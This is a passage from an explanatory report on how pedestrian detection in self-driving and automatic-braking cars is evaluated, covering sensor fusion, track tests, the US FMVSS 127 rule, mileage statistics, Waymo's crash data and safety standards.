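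The result also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car fails to react only when both miss a pedestrian, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If both sensors have to agree, most false alarms disappear, but a car whose sensors each independently miss 10% of pedestrians will fail to react to 19% of them. Two cars with identical sensors and detectors can therefore miss very different numbers of people. To measure the effect, an evaluator has to count the pedestrians that both sensors missed, which can't be worked out from their separate scores.

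### Driving models that output no boxes

End-to-end driving models learn to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Some never output boxes, so their detection miss rate can't be measured. Others output boxes as a side task, which can help with training, but the planned path doesn't have to depend on those boxes. Such a model might draw an accurate box around a pedestrian and still not brake, or brake for a pedestrian it drew no box around.

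An evaluator can still test whether a pedestrian changes the path, for example by adding one to a photograph, as *SparseWAM* does. If the path stays the same, the model may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected them and not reacted. To distinguish these cases, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal features whether a pedestrian is present. A successful probe shows that the features contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

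A model that can't see pedestrians can still score well when its path is compared with a human driver's. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a simple network that received the car's recent motion and a command such as "turn left", but no camera or lidar data. Its paths were about as close to the human driver's as those of leading end-to-end models. This is possible because, in most recorded driving, the car continues much as it was already moving.

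### Braking for dummies on a test track

Track tests measure the whole system, from sensors to brakes, and they work equally well for a car that outputs no bounding boxes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, rates new cars by driving them towards dummies. In its night tests, an adult dummy crosses in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph, or stands in the car's lane as it approaches at 25 or 37 mph. When IIHS introduced these tests in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating.

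Children are harder to avoid because they often appear late. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring association, tested four new sedans in daylight at 20 mph. The cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs, and a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars in 89%. At night the cars' systems were ineffective even for adults. Newer cars may do much better.

In a 2025 study, IIHS tested whether reflective clothing helps cars detect pedestrians. Three 2023 models drove at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road, under varied street lighting and with the dummy in different outfits, some black and some with reflective material. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing make people easier for human drivers to see, but they made some of the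 cars perform worse. The Forester uses two cameras, while the other two models combine a camera with radar, so the number of sensors is a poor predictor of how well a car detects people.

Crash records show the same weakness in the dark as the track tests. A 2022 IIHS study found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but no fewer on unlit roads at night. AutoVision News' *NHTSA Finalizes AEB Ruling With New Requirements for Speed & Nighttime Detection* mentions this weakness and AAA's 2024 finding that automatic braking in reverse needs improvement, especially when a child is behind the car.

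### What the US braking rule requires

The US has written tests like these into law. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the rule's text as of August 2026. A system must be able to brake for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph), and in the tests below the car must not touch the dummy:

| Scenario | Dummy | Car's speed | Light |
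|---|---|---|---|
| Walks across from the right, meets the car's right side | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Walks across from the right, meets the car's centre | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Runs across from the left | Adult | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Walks out from behind two parked cars | Child | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | Adult | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
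| Walks along the car's path, facing away | Adult | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The only test with a child is in daylight, so a system that never detected children at night could still pass. All the tests take place on a dry, high-grip surface, without rain, fog or smoke. But the night tests are demanding, because the track must be almost completely dark apart from the car's headlamps, and the car must pass with both low and high beams.

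The rule doesn't include a detection score, but its child test limits how long detection can take. The dummy walks at 5 km/h, and the car travels at up to 50 km/h. The dummy can emerge from behind the parked cars as little as 2.2 metres from the point where it would meet the centre of the car. At top speed, the car is then about 22 metres from that point. Braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, to detect the dummy, confirm the track and build up the braking force.

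The rule also requires tests for false alarms, but only in two situations. At 80 km/h, the car must not brake sharply for a steel plate on the road or for the gap between two parked cars. The rule doesn't specify how many times testers must repeat each run. A system that hits the dummy in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

Most manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were settled, but the proposal is open for comment and the original dates still apply. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

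NHTSA proposed the delay because 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light in its preliminary tests. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA's tests of five cars before it issued the rule give the group some support. The 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid passed every pedestrian test at the highest required speed, while the other four cars each failed at least one night test with low beams, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The Corolla's results show that an ordinary car can meet the standard, but not that every manufacturer can meet it reliably in heavier vehicles.

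Two other announcements are easy to mistake for evidence that vehicles pass these tests. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have automatic braking, but those systems don't necessarily meet the new rule. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* (2026) lists 102 models that passed, but those tests measure how badly the car's front would injure a pedestrian, not whether the car would brake.

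### How many miles would show that a car is safe

The most direct way to measure safety is to let cars drive and count the injuries. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to go. They started from US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and used a confidence level of 95%:

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
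|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row is the rule of three applied to miles, since 3 ÷ 1.09 is about 2.75. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers can't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

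Measuring the rate of pedestrian deaths takes still more driving because they are rarer. About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022, when people drove 3.2 trillion miles. To show that it kills fewer pedestrians per mile, a fleet would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles without killing one.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach, but by the end of June 2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its cars were involved in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With only seven crashes, the uncertainty is considerable, but even a cautious reading gives a reduction of about 84%. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It doesn't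 report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Waymo estimates the figure of 93 from police-reported crashes on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the number of human injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is why Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar far too low. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.

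The pedestrian result doesn't depend much on either choice. The table shows what happens without the correction for unreported crashes, and if the comparison were with drivers who injure half as many pedestrians as average, which is an assumption chosen for illustration:

| Human benchmark | Pedestrian-injury crashes expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 93 | 93% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% |
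| Drivers who injure half as many | 46 | 85% |
| Both changes | 32 | 78% |

The best outside check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study has no separate figure for pedestrians.

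Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in judging which crashes are reportable. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but this doesn't contradict the 35% result because those figures cover a longer period and count only injury crashes.

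IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. Waymo's competitors haven't published theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. NAMIC, a trade group for insurance companies, says its members still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of claims (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

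These are good reasons not to apply the 93% to another company, a snowy city or a motorway. But on the streets where Waymo operates, its cars very probably injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

### What an average over miles can hide

A low injury rate is better evidence of safety than any detector score because it includes the effects of tracking, extra sensors, cautious planning and every condition the cars met, in proportion to how often they met it. If Waymo's camera detector missed 40% of small pedestrians in single frames, that would be a reason to investigate, but the number of crashes would still be seven, not 93.

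But a crash rate is also an average, and it can hide a rare failure just as mean average precision can. Suppose children were the victims in 5 of the 93 crashes expected of human drivers and in 5 of Waymo's 7. The cars would then be no safer than human drivers for children, but the published reduction would still be 93%. Nothing suggests this is the case, but the total alone isn't enough to rule it out.

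Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, so a fault in the newest version would at first barely affect the total. A large fleet can catch a general decline fairly quickly. At the human rate of 93 crashes in 271.3 million miles, a new version would have to drive about 8.7 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show that it is better than human drivers, and Waymo's fleet covers that distance in a few weeks. But if one pedestrian crash in 50 involved a child at night, the same test for those crashes would take about 435 million miles, more than the fleet has ever driven.

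For such cases, labelled images and track tests can provide evidence much sooner. An evaluator can collect 1,000 images of children at night in a few months and learn whether the detector usually finds them. The result can reveal a serious weakness before the car encounters children on the road at night, though it can't be used to predict how many the car would injure.

### What the safety standards ask for

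A developer might hope that a safety standard would settle how good a detector has to be. None of the main ones sets a maximum miss rate:

| Standard or rule | What it asks for | Numerical limit relevant to perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for conditions in which a system causes harm although nothing is broken | None; the developer sets the criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for AI components, and evidence that the data and tests support them | None |
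| UL 4600 | A safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe | None; the developer chooses indicators to monitor |
| UN Regulation 152, automatic braking | Track tests with cars and pedestrian dummies | At most 10% of pedestrian test runs may fail |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Proof of how far ahead the sensors detect road users | At least 46 metres for a car limited to 60 km/h |
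| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving | Safety assessment, track and road tests, reporting after approval | An indicative one death per 10 million hours |
| US Standard No. 127 | The braking tests described above | No contact with the dummy |

ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to missed pedestrians because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and a detector that overlooks a child is usually working as designed. Under the standard, developers should identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from known conditions, and look for unknown ones. A miss rate for children at night would be useful evidence of this work, as long as the developer explains why the rate is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to the AI component, including whether its training and test data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. UL 4600 requires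 the safety argument to address perception failures and to be kept up to date once the cars are on the road.

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to setting a detection threshold. It requires a detection range of 46 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in about 2.8 seconds, but it doesn't specify how often the sensors may miss a person at that distance.

It would be hard to choose one maximum miss rate for all vehicles. A per-frame miss rate of 10% could be harmless in a slow shuttle with lidar and unacceptable in a fast car with one camera, and a developer could meet almost any limit by testing on easy images. But when developers set their own criteria, outsiders often can't see them or judge whether they are strict enough.

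A developer can use a safety target such as the EU's to calculate how often a particular car may miss a pedestrian. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once an hour, missed pedestrians may account for a tenth of the permitted deaths, and one miss in ten is fatal. The car may then miss at most one pedestrian in 10 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take 30 million encounters without a miss, so the developer has to combine several kinds of evidence, such as the detector's miss rate, the correlation between frames and the share of pedestrians that all the sensors miss together. The correlations need the most scrutiny, because treating related failures as independent can make the estimated risk thousands of times too low.
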